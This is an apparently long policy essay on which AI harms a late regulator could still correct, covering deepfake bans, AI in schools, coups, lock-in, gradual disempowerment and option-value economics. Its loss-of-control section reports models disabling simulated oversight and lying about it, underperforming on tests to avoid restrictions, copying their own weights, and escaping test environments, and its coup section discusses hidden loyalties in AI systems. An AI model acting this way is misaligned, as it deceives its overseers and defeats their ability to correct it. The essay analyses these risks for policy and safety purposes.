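On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten nudify sites most visited from the EU were still online. Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a statement by two Green members of the European Parliament, summarises the tests behind this finding. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Researchers gave each site a realistic AI-generated photograph of a person. No site rejected it, and five produced a nude image for free.

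One day is too short to judge the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, but some of the delay was avoidable. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline, and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that in June many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

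Downloadable models are a harder problem. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven of them undressed the person in a photograph after one simple request. Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026) reports that the researchers also put up a decoy app, which recorded more than 1,000 requests in a week without making any images. Nearly three quarters of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those asked for the person in the picture to be undressed. Regulators can close a website, but its owner can open another with the same model, and someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't need a website.

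The case for the ban is that most people won't go to that trouble. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. The response to Grok gives this view some support. Several governments, notably Malaysia's, blocked or restricted the chatbot, and some lifted their bans once the company had added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Action after the fact can therefore reduce the number of new victims considerably, but it can do much less for people whose pictures are already in circulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is far from enough (Mediafax, *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială*, 2026).

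### Dependence on data centres and AI services

Data centres show most of Collingridge's signs of a technology that is hard to correct, including large size and high cost. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It expected AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase. The power stations and transmission lines built to supply data centres can last for decades, and investors who have paid for them will want to keep using them.

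This is a reason to expect resistance to change, but the harm is not irreversible in the way a death is. An owner can switch off a data centre or use it for other kinds of computing, and a grid can send the electricity to other users. The agency also does not expect companies to build all the planned projects, since those in places such as Texas and Denmark far exceed what local grids can support. Cancelling a planned project costs much less than closing a data centre after ten years.

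People and firms also come to rely on AI services that others control. The UN panel found that most countries depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. It cites one estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. This imbalance also raises concerns about the concentration of power. Suppliers can cut off access with little warning, as Anthropic did in June 2026 in response to the American export order.

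Customers can often move to a competitor, and the June episode is not evidence of permanent harm. Open-weight models offer better protection, because a firm with its own copy can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. This also means that a dangerous release cannot be reversed. But a government that restricts open models to prevent misuse may leave its companies more dependent on foreign suppliers.

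Suppliers can also make it hard to leave. Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* reports that Google said in November 2026 that American school districts that ban AI would not be able to use Google Search. A district that wanted to keep chatbots out of its classrooms would have to give up a tool that teachers have used for years. This obstacle comes from a business decision that Google could reverse at any time. It would be harder to recover if staff had forgotten how to do the work themselves, or if competing firms had closed. Both seem plausible, but there is little good evidence yet on how fast either happens.

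### Does AI do lasting damage to learning?

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52, mostly randomised trials, that could test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) notes that just 10 of the 52 involved students or teachers in American schools, so the results may not apply to schools in general.

Students tended to learn less when AI did the work for them. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI to prepare a presentation finished faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. American students who had AI draft their essays wrote better ones, but the advantage vanished when they next wrote without AI. On an American mathematics platform, students began to spend less time on practice problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they later did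 relatively badly on the kind they could paste. Some studies found that students learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice, while others found no benefit.

The most worrying result comes from a separate experiment, in which Brazilian middle-school pupils who had relied heavily on AI for one creative task did worse on the next than pupils who had never had it, according to EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* (2026).

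None of this proves permanent damage. A student who skips practice can usually make it up later. To show that the harm lasts, researchers would have to follow students for years, including a long period without AI. Some of the follow-up tests in the Stanford review came only three days to a week after the lesson. Walker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the gains persist, and such short studies can't show whether the losses persist either.

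The evidence that AI improves learning is also poor. Nearly 40 papers have combined earlier studies and concluded that AI helps students. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at an Indiana community college, audited 14 of them. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that all 14 failed basic standards for that kind of research. Researchers had cited them more than 3,000 times, and a journal has retracted one. One of the underlying studies gave nursing students three hours a week with an instructor using AI and compared them to students who had no study sessions, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education*.

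Schools may also be slow to notice a problem. Students often enjoy working with AI and can believe they are learning more when they aren't, so they have little reason to complain. Catching up probably gets harder over time in subjects such as mathematics, where each year's lessons depend on the last. If researchers began a ten-year study now, most of today's pupils would have left school before it ended.

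New York City has banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils and limited it in high schools. Sina Rismanchian, who studies AI in mathematics teaching, told Education Week that this was an interesting balance and that schools should treat such rules as experiments they can revise. The ban may deprive some children of a useful tutor, but the city can lift it when better studies are available. Until then, older students' experience could help show whether the younger ones are missing anything.

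## Which future harms could not be corrected afterwards?

The hardest harms to correct would be those that remove the people able to correct them. This could happen if AI systems escaped human control, if a small group used AI to seize a government, or if a regime used AI to make itself permanent. A pandemic started with AI's help might kill millions of people but would probably leave governments able to fight it. People could also gradually lose influence over their own institutions, and a regulator that starts late has the best chance of still being useful against this harm.

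None of these harms has happened. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, history and arguments about incentives, so it is much weaker than the evidence on fake sexual images or released model weights.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a good test of when a loss of power is permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating a decision to a machine doesn't meet the test if people can still change the machine's objectives or take the decision back. But a loss of power could meet the test even if people were numerous, prosperous and formally in charge of everything.

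### Losing control of AI systems

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in an environment that gives them the opportunity.

An irreversible harm could begin with an ordinary training mistake. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on a game in which the coin it had to collect was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, but its behaviour looked perfect until the researchers moved the coin.

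A more capable system with a wrong goal of this kind might pass its tests, and a company might connect it to a bank, a power grid or a cloud computing service. Even if the system were not conscious or hostile, it could then hide its actions, switch off the monitoring or copy itself to other computers, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes.

Developers can correct a mistake in an AI system while every copy runs on computers they control. They can no longer correct it once copies are running where nobody can find them all, or once hospitals, banks and armies depend so heavily on the system that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

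Researchers have seen crude versions of several of these steps. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server.

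In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, because agents still failed at long tasks and models could not pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Part of that assessment is out of date, because it relied on evidence from 2025 and the best models' time horizon has since reached about 27 hours. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

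Many experts still think such a catastrophe is implausible, either because they believe AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experiments also make misbehaviour easy, since telling a model to succeed at all costs is close to inviting it to break the rules. An actual loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world while people tried to stop it.

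This is a good reason to expect any single escape by today's models to fail. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 did not come close to escaping human control permanently. The same reason is less reassuring if stronger models make thousands of attempts, particularly as Anthropic took months to notice its own models' escapes.

### AI-assisted pandemics

Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would need expert knowledge, materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. AI mainly helps with the knowledge, and increasingly with practical advice that people used to get only from experienced colleagues. If the attacker succeeded, travellers could spread the disease before doctors recognised it.

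Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without proof that the models would help novices make weapons, because their tests could not rule it out.

Trials that compare people using AI with people using only the internet have given mixed results. Early ones found little or no benefit from AI. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The early trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and better models soon made the results obsolete. Researchers risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties if they test the dangerous tasks directly, so better evidence may be slow to arrive.

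The problem includes chatbots and the specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other biological molecules. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Developers can therefore no longer withdraw these high-risk tools, which make up about one in seven of the best-performing ones.

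The main doubt is whether a lack of knowledge is holding attackers back. Some experts think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and regulated materials, or to carry out difficult procedures without mistakes. If they are right, AI mostly helps people who already have training, a smaller but more dangerous group.

An outbreak usually cannot be contained once infected people have carried it to many cities. In 2020 the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic 71 days after it learned of the first cluster of cases. No government could set up a regulator in that time. Even after a disease has spread widely, health services could still save many people with vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. A pandemic is therefore less final than a loss of control over AI, unless it is severe enough to destroy the governments fighting it.

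### A coup without accomplices

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. Plotters have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them may refuse, resign or warn someone.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that AI could remove this protection. A head of state or a general might replace human staff with AI systems, perhaps for good reasons such as cost or speed. If those systems obeyed one person, that person would no longer need to persuade anyone else.

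AI could make a coup easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance is about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the odds would differ, but there would still be hundreds fewer chances for somebody to object.

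Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two other routes to a takeover. The head of an AI project might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, so that they pass every inspection and then obey the project head instead of the army. Or a few insiders might keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy until they were powerful enough to take over.

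After a successful coup, the plotters would control the courts, the police and any AI regulator. Correction is therefore easy only beforehand, while enough people in the army and the civil service can still refuse orders. A government that buys equipment to replace these people could lose that chance years before anyone attempts a coup.

No state has yet replaced its soldiers or officials with AI on anything like this scale. The idea of a hidden loyalty has some experimental support. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could keep a concealed behaviour through later safety training, but they did not show that a robot army could secretly serve a commander.

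AI staff might also make coups harder. Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, and the systems couldn't be bribed or coerced by threats to their families. The plotters would also have to rely on systems that nobody can yet reliably control, and might accidentally hand power to them. Whether AI protects a constitution or helps overthrow it will depend on who decides what the systems must refuse, and on whether anyone outside the chain of command can check those rules.

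### Who owns the computing power?

The more computing power an organisation has, the more copies of a model it can run. According to the UN panel, 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. At that ratio, the United States could run five copies of a model for each copy China could run.

The panel warns that concentrating so much capability in a few firms and countries could allow what it calls authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. It adds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that a few countries control critical supplies for making AI chips. A group that took over one or two of the companies or governments involved would gain far more than by taking over a typical business.

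The national figures overstate how concentrated power is now, because rival companies own the American machines and are subject to courts and elections. Other countries can also build data centres, and chips lose much of their value within several years, so a lead in computing power needs constant renewal. That lead would become hard to reverse if the leaders used AI to improve their own AI too quickly for anyone else to catch up, or if they controlled the supply of chips and refused to sell.

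Concentration has one advantage for a regulator. A few hundred very large sites are much easier to inspect than millions of small ones.

### Why a regime might stop decaying

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (dated October 2022 in Forethought's *Carl Shulman*), argues that artificial general intelligence could remove the weaknesses that have ended even very successful regimes. Dictators die and their heirs want different things, officials lose faith or take bribes, later generations reinterpret the founding documents, and eventually rebels or foreign armies win.

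Software does not age, and a computer can copy it exactly. A damaged copy can also be repaired from the others. Suppose a regime stores its goals in three places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the regime compares the copies every year and restores any that differs from the other two, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about one in 3,400. With more copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is much lower.

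A written constitution also decays because nobody alive knows what its writers would have said about a new problem. A regime could store AI systems that understood its founders' aims in detail and consult them about new cases. It could also staff its courts and police with AI systems and regularly compare these with the stored ones, to keep them from drifting away from the official doctrine. If the regime also had overwhelming economic and military power, outsiders could not remove it.

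Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They describe what would be technologically feasible and do not say that anyone will build one.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. He gives the example of ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty made Confucianism its official doctrine. Confucian ideas then kept much of their influence for about two thousand years. AI could make values much harder to change once they are established.

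MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, a world government that fixed its values in 1700 might have kept slavery forever, with leaders who thought they were preserving what was good. Locking in values is dangerous even when well-meaning people do it, because they can't tell which of their beliefs later generations would have found appalling.

People define lock-in in different ways. Under one definition in *What is lock-in?*, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A ban on slavery could be locked in this way, and few people would object. Riedel's narrower definition describes the situation that nobody could later correct, an AI-based world order with a single decision-maker at the top whose values don't change.

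There is almost no direct evidence that AI can make a regime permanent. The argument depends on developers learning to give AI systems goals that stay fixed, which the coin experiment suggests they can't yet do reliably. A regime that tried it today would probably preserve goals it did not intend. A ruler would also have to defeat or win over every serious rival. As long as several strong states remain independent, outside pressure might still break a regime that nobody inside it could change.

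### Losing influence without a coup

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger they called *gradual disempowerment*. States and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff. Governments then get more of their revenue from AI and less from wages, so strikes and tax revolts put less pressure on them. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and officials rely on AI to draft and interpret laws.

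Each of these decisions could be sensible, and no AI system would need to plot against anyone. People who lost economic influence would find it harder to defend themselves politically, and vice versa. By the time most people objected, institutions might have no practical reason to listen to them.

Oil states are a partial precedent for a future government funded by AI. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, compares such a government with those that live on oil revenue and have little need of their citizens' labour. The paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many people there live well but have little say in government, which is a better illustration of disempowerment. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, stayed democratic.

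*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that before people compete with fully independent AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but the assistants lead their members to act against their own values, important work could move away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

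The labour market has not yet moved far in this direction. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers and governments still need human labour, so people still have most of the influence that comes from supplying it.

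### How much would AI have to need people?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to find the point at which that influence runs out. It treats people and AI systems as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, and asks when a deal could leave both better off than they would be without each other, even if the AI gives no weight to people's welfare. Such a deal exists only if:

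θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s)

Here θ is the share of its output that the AI could produce without people, m is the share of resources needed to keep human workers and institutions going, and s is the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of the resources people hold. If s is 10, people need only a tenth of their former resources to be just as well off.

Suppose that s is 10 and m is 20%. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone gains from paying people their 20%, because it then produces 80%, but an AI that could produce 90% alone would lose by paying. The AI stops gaining from the deal once it can produce 80% alone, well before it can produce everything without people. People might get a bad bargain even earlier if the AI is a much stronger negotiator.

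People who are no longer useful to an AI could still protect their welfare for a while by threatening to damage its output. In this example, if the AI didn't need people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller share as the AI grows more productive, so the threat weakens. Once people are neither useful nor dangerous enough, their welfare depends on whether the AI cares about it.

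The model does not show that this will happen. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it improves, and acknowledges that the economy might keep creating new work for them. Others cited by Mohseni think that an AI that did not need people would also have less reason to harm them, or that property law would let people live on what they own. The model's result may be more useful if AI remains a tool, because everyone else would then have to bargain with the people who control it.

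### Would everybody lose power, or only most people?

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could vanish but not that people as a whole would lose control. It argues that people own companies and machines, so the income would go to them, and governments could tax any that went to AI systems. People would also choose what to watch and buy, even if AI made all of it. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost their own power.

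Davidson therefore expects gradual change to end with a few people in charge, unless the AI systems are misaligned. In rough notes from a couple of days' work, he guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For a citizen who loses all influence, it may not matter much whether a few others have kept theirs.

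Defenders of the original thesis reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still earn. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, a supporter of the thesis doubts that people would keep their property in practice if they owned a vast machine economy but neither produced anything nor made the decisions. The supporter concedes that keeping them alive would be very cheap, so the outcome isn't settled.

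The British monarchy is a common example in this debate. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends them. Critics point out that Parliament's supporters executed one English king and drove out another, so the history may fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also criticises the scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the decline, and for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise, strike, boycott products or elect different leaders long before AI reaches the abilities they fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

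This is a convincing criticism of any forecast in which people do nothing, but it does not show that people who resisted would win. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a conflict could also give a government an excuse to automate its police. Opposition is most useful early, while employers and governments still need people's work.

### What could a late regulator still stop?

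A regulator formed after the first clear evidence of danger could do a great deal if that evidence were a warning, but much less if the harm had already happened.

| Harm | Possible first clear evidence | What a regulator formed afterwards could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An escape that people contain | Prevent a worse one, if it is ready in time |
| Loss of control | An escape that nobody can contain | Almost nothing |
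| AI-assisted pandemic | The outbreak | Make another attack less likely, but not stop this one |
| AI-enabled coup | One leader's AI replaces soldiers or officials | Stop the replacement, if the leader still obeys the law |
| AI-enabled coup | The coup | Nothing, because the plotters would control it |
| Lock-in | A regime hands its courts, police and succession to AI | Little from inside the country; other states might help |
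| Gradual disempowerment | Wages and workers' share of taxes fall for years | Quite a lot, while people can still vote, strike or withhold money |

AI systems have already escaped human control, though the escapes were contained, so a regulator set up now would be responding to a warning. It might still be too slow. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules on general-purpose models, and a serious escape might come sooner.

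Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than coups or AI takeovers because people will understand it better as it develops and could use AI to help them respond. That is plausible, but governments have not reliably regulated slow harms, such as asbestos disease and climate change, in time. With AI, the people demanding a rule would also lose influence during the delay, as companies and states came to need them less.

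*Position* recommends that governments pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. A tax passed early could still fail, because a later government could repeal it or spend the money on itself. But a promise to introduce one later would be less reliable because, in Mohseni's account of bargaining, a party that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to.

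## When is it better to act before the evidence is clear?

It is better to restrict a technology early if its harm would be permanent and a fairly short delay would probably show whether the danger is real. The case for acting early is much weaker if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, or if the restriction would itself do lasting damage.

Both sides of this debate recommend waiting, which causes some confusion. One side wants companies to wait before releasing a system, and the other wants governments to wait before regulating it. Economists have studied both kinds of waiting since the 1970s, mostly for wilderness and pollution. Their models show which facts the answer depends on, though they can't remove the evidence dilemma.

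### What an open choice is worth

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year brought the idea into environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with the example of a piece of land that someone can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, but they will know by the time the later decision is due. Because development is permanent, the owner will still have a choice then only if the land has been left alone.

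Fisher defines option value as the difference between two expected results:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E is the expected value. The first term is the expected result if the owner learns the facts and then picks the better course. The second is the expected result if the owner has to choose based on the averages. The difference is never negative, because at worst the owner learns nothing useful and chooses as before. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

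The OECD notes that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Someone who would know no more next year than today gains nothing by keeping the choice open.

### A worked example

Suppose a company asks a regulator for permission to publish a model's weights. The model would bring a benefit B in each of two periods. The release would cause a permanent loss H with probability p, and one period of testing would show for certain whether it would. H is larger than B, so nobody would knowingly release a harmful model.

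Releasing now is worth 2B − pH on average. If the regulator must decide now or never, it should approve the release when that figure is positive:

H < 2B/p

If the regulator can wait, it gives up the first period's benefit and approves the release in the second period only if the model proves harmless. That is worth (1 − p)B. Releasing now is best only if 2B − pH is larger, which means:

H < B(1 + p)/p

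If p is 5%, the first limit is 40B and the second is 21B. A regulator that overlooks the option to wait will therefore approve releases with a possible loss between 21B and 40B, when it would do better to test them first.

| Possible permanent loss | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 1.5B | 0.95B | Release now |
| 21B | 0.95B | 0.95B | Either |
| 30B | 0.5B | 0.95B | Wait |
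| 40B | 0 | 0.95B | Wait |
| 50B | −0.5B | 0.95B | Wait |

The top row shows that option value doesn't always justify a delay. Testing would still be useful there, but not useful enough to make up for losing half the benefits.

If the model would be useful for ten periods instead of two, waiting one period loses only a tenth of the benefits. The now-or-never limit rises to 200B, but the limit for releasing now rises only to 29B. A short delay therefore loses little of the benefit of something people will use for years, but much of the benefit of a model that a better one will replace in a few months.

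The quality of the tests matters just as much. Suppose they never flag a safe model but sometimes miss a harmful one. In the two-period example, the regulator should wait only if the tests have at least a 51% chance of catching a harmful model, and otherwise decide immediately. This is a difficulty for AI because some models can detect when people are testing them.

### How a slow institution changes the sum

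In the example, the whole loss becomes unavoidable on the day of release. Many harms instead build up until somebody stops them. Suppose a harmful model does permanent damage h in each period, and institutions take L periods to stop it. The total damage is hL, and the expected harm at the time of release is:

phL

Expected harm therefore rises in proportion to the lag. It rises much faster if use of the model, and the damage with it, doubles every period. In that case the expected harm is:

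ph(2^L − 1)

The table uses a 5% chance of harm and damage of 10B in the first period.

| Periods before institutions act | Total damage, steady use | Expected harm | Total damage, doubling use | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10B | 0.5B | 10B | 0.5B |
| 2 | 20B | 1B | 30B | 1.5B |
| 3 | 30B | 1.5B | 70B | 3.5B |
| 5 | 50B | 2.5B | 310B | 15.5B |

If the benefits are the same as before, immediate release is still best only when the total damage would be below 21B. Institutions would have to act within two periods if use is steady, or within one if use keeps doubling.

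The right decision about a release therefore depends partly on how fast the regulator is. The same model, with the same kind of users, may be worth the risk in a country with a quick regulator but not in a country with a slow one. This gives people who want new models sooner a good reason to want faster regulators.

### Why a better technology might need more patience

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that raises growth but may be dangerous. In their model, each sector chooses between the old technology and the new one. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's abilities, because misusing a more capable system does more harm.

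In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. If none has happened, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

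Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should, perhaps surprisingly, take longer to spread. A technology that improves quickly also becomes more dangerous quickly, so being unable to abandon it is worse. Its expected benefits in the distant future are also larger, so losing a few years at the start matters less by comparison.

The result does not hold for the first sectors to adopt. The two technologies start out equally good, so the faster one becomes worth using sooner. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. After about 22 years, when only about 7% of sectors have switched in either case, all the remaining sectors should adopt the faster technology later than they would the slower one. The result also does not hold where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces,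 because faster growth is then a reason for faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, a social network might profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Taxes on use would slow adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could also help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

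The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people know very little about the true values of their model's inputs, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption, and called it "independent learning".

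### What if people can learn only by using it?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks this assumption is often wrong for AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) distinguishes "lab learning", which can happen without real users, from learning by doing, which requires them. If a harm can be discovered only through real use, delaying adoption postpones the benefits without revealing the harm.

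In a simple version of his model, AI brings a benefit B in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10B in each period of use. People can stop using it at any time. If they could never learn whether it was harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 10%. But if one period of full use shows whether it is harmful, they can stop before the second, so adoption is worth the risk up to about an 18% chance of harm.

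The table shows how the possibility of learning changes the best rate of early adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI at the present odds, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try a little |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

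Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real use. Researchers can test what a chatbot writes in a laboratory, but not how teachers, pupils and examiners will change their behaviour over several years once everyone has one.

Gans is probably right about those harms, but they can sometimes be studied outside the laboratory without releasing the technology to the whole country. Controlled trials have already found that some students learn less when AI does their work. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article, Gans recommends small experiments that could reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that trying a technology in a few sectors may be worthwhile, so they disagree with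 Gans less than their main results suggest.

Learning by doing also works badly when harm takes a long time to appear. Gans's two-period model assumes that full use reveals the harm in time for people to respond. But millions of people used asbestos for decades before its victims fell ill, so faster adoption would only have meant more victims. With an engineered pandemic or an AI system that permanently escapes human control, people might not learn of the harm until the disaster had already happened.

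Keeping an AI system away from customers does not always preserve the option of turning back, because laboratory research has risks of its own. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". AI models can also escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### The permanent costs of regulation

Option value can also be a reason not to regulate. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) gives the example of a power company that has to install expensive equipment to clean its smoke. If the pollution later proves nearly harmless, the company can't get its money back. A government that waits for better evidence can still avoid imposing that cost.

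In environmental policy, a government can regret doing too little if a problem proves serious, because people are left with damage that can't be undone. It can also regret doing too much if the problem proves minor, because the money spent can't be recovered. Greater uncertainty strengthens the arguments for both acting early and waiting, so it does not by itself favour either.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) found that uncertainty generally favoured delay. In the model, a government can pay a large sum to end emissions of a pollutant permanently. In one example where the pollution never decays, the government should act immediately if it knows how the pollution will build up, but wait until 6.7 million tons have accumulated if uncertainty is moderate, or 16.2 million if it is great. Uncertainty favours waiting because regulation commits people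 to a long series of costs, while another month without it adds only a month's pollution.

This argument applies fairly well to AI harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a supplier. It doesn't apply to the release of dangerous weights, where the entire loss can occur in one day without a rule. Pindyck also admits that treating all the costs of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme. A reporting duty that a government can drop next year locks in much less spending than equipment for a power station.

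Pindyck reviewed studies of climate policy and found that those that ignored the possibility of a catastrophe gave some support for moving slowly. Studies that included it could favour earlier and stricter action, but only if emissions greatly increased the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would happen anyway, cutting emissions has costs but doesn't make anyone safer. A country faces the same problem if it stops its own AI companies from building a dangerous system and a rival builds it anyway. The climate studies that included a catastrophe mostly assumed its effects instead of inferring them from evidence.

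*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours keeping options open more often than economists had recognised, but not always. It may not do so if people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### Rules that fix the wrong picture

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks it is better to wait than to make a poor early guess permanent. He worries less about wasted money than about mistaken ideas being written into law. A government that acts early has to describe a technology it doesn't yet understand. Companies then hire lawyers to comply with that description and officials build careers around it, which makes the law harder to change.

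The EU's AI Act partly supports him, since ChatGPT made the Act's first draft out of date. But legislators updated the draft, so a poor initial understanding isn't always permanent. The danger is greater in a legislature that seldom returns to a subject. Mistaken restrictions have lasted for decades, even when they were easy to repeal.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour making society more resilient. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people and organisations had to change how they worked, and they expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They want governments to collect better evidence and strengthen defences that help against many kinds of misuse. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because society would then depend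 on those few never making a serious mistake.

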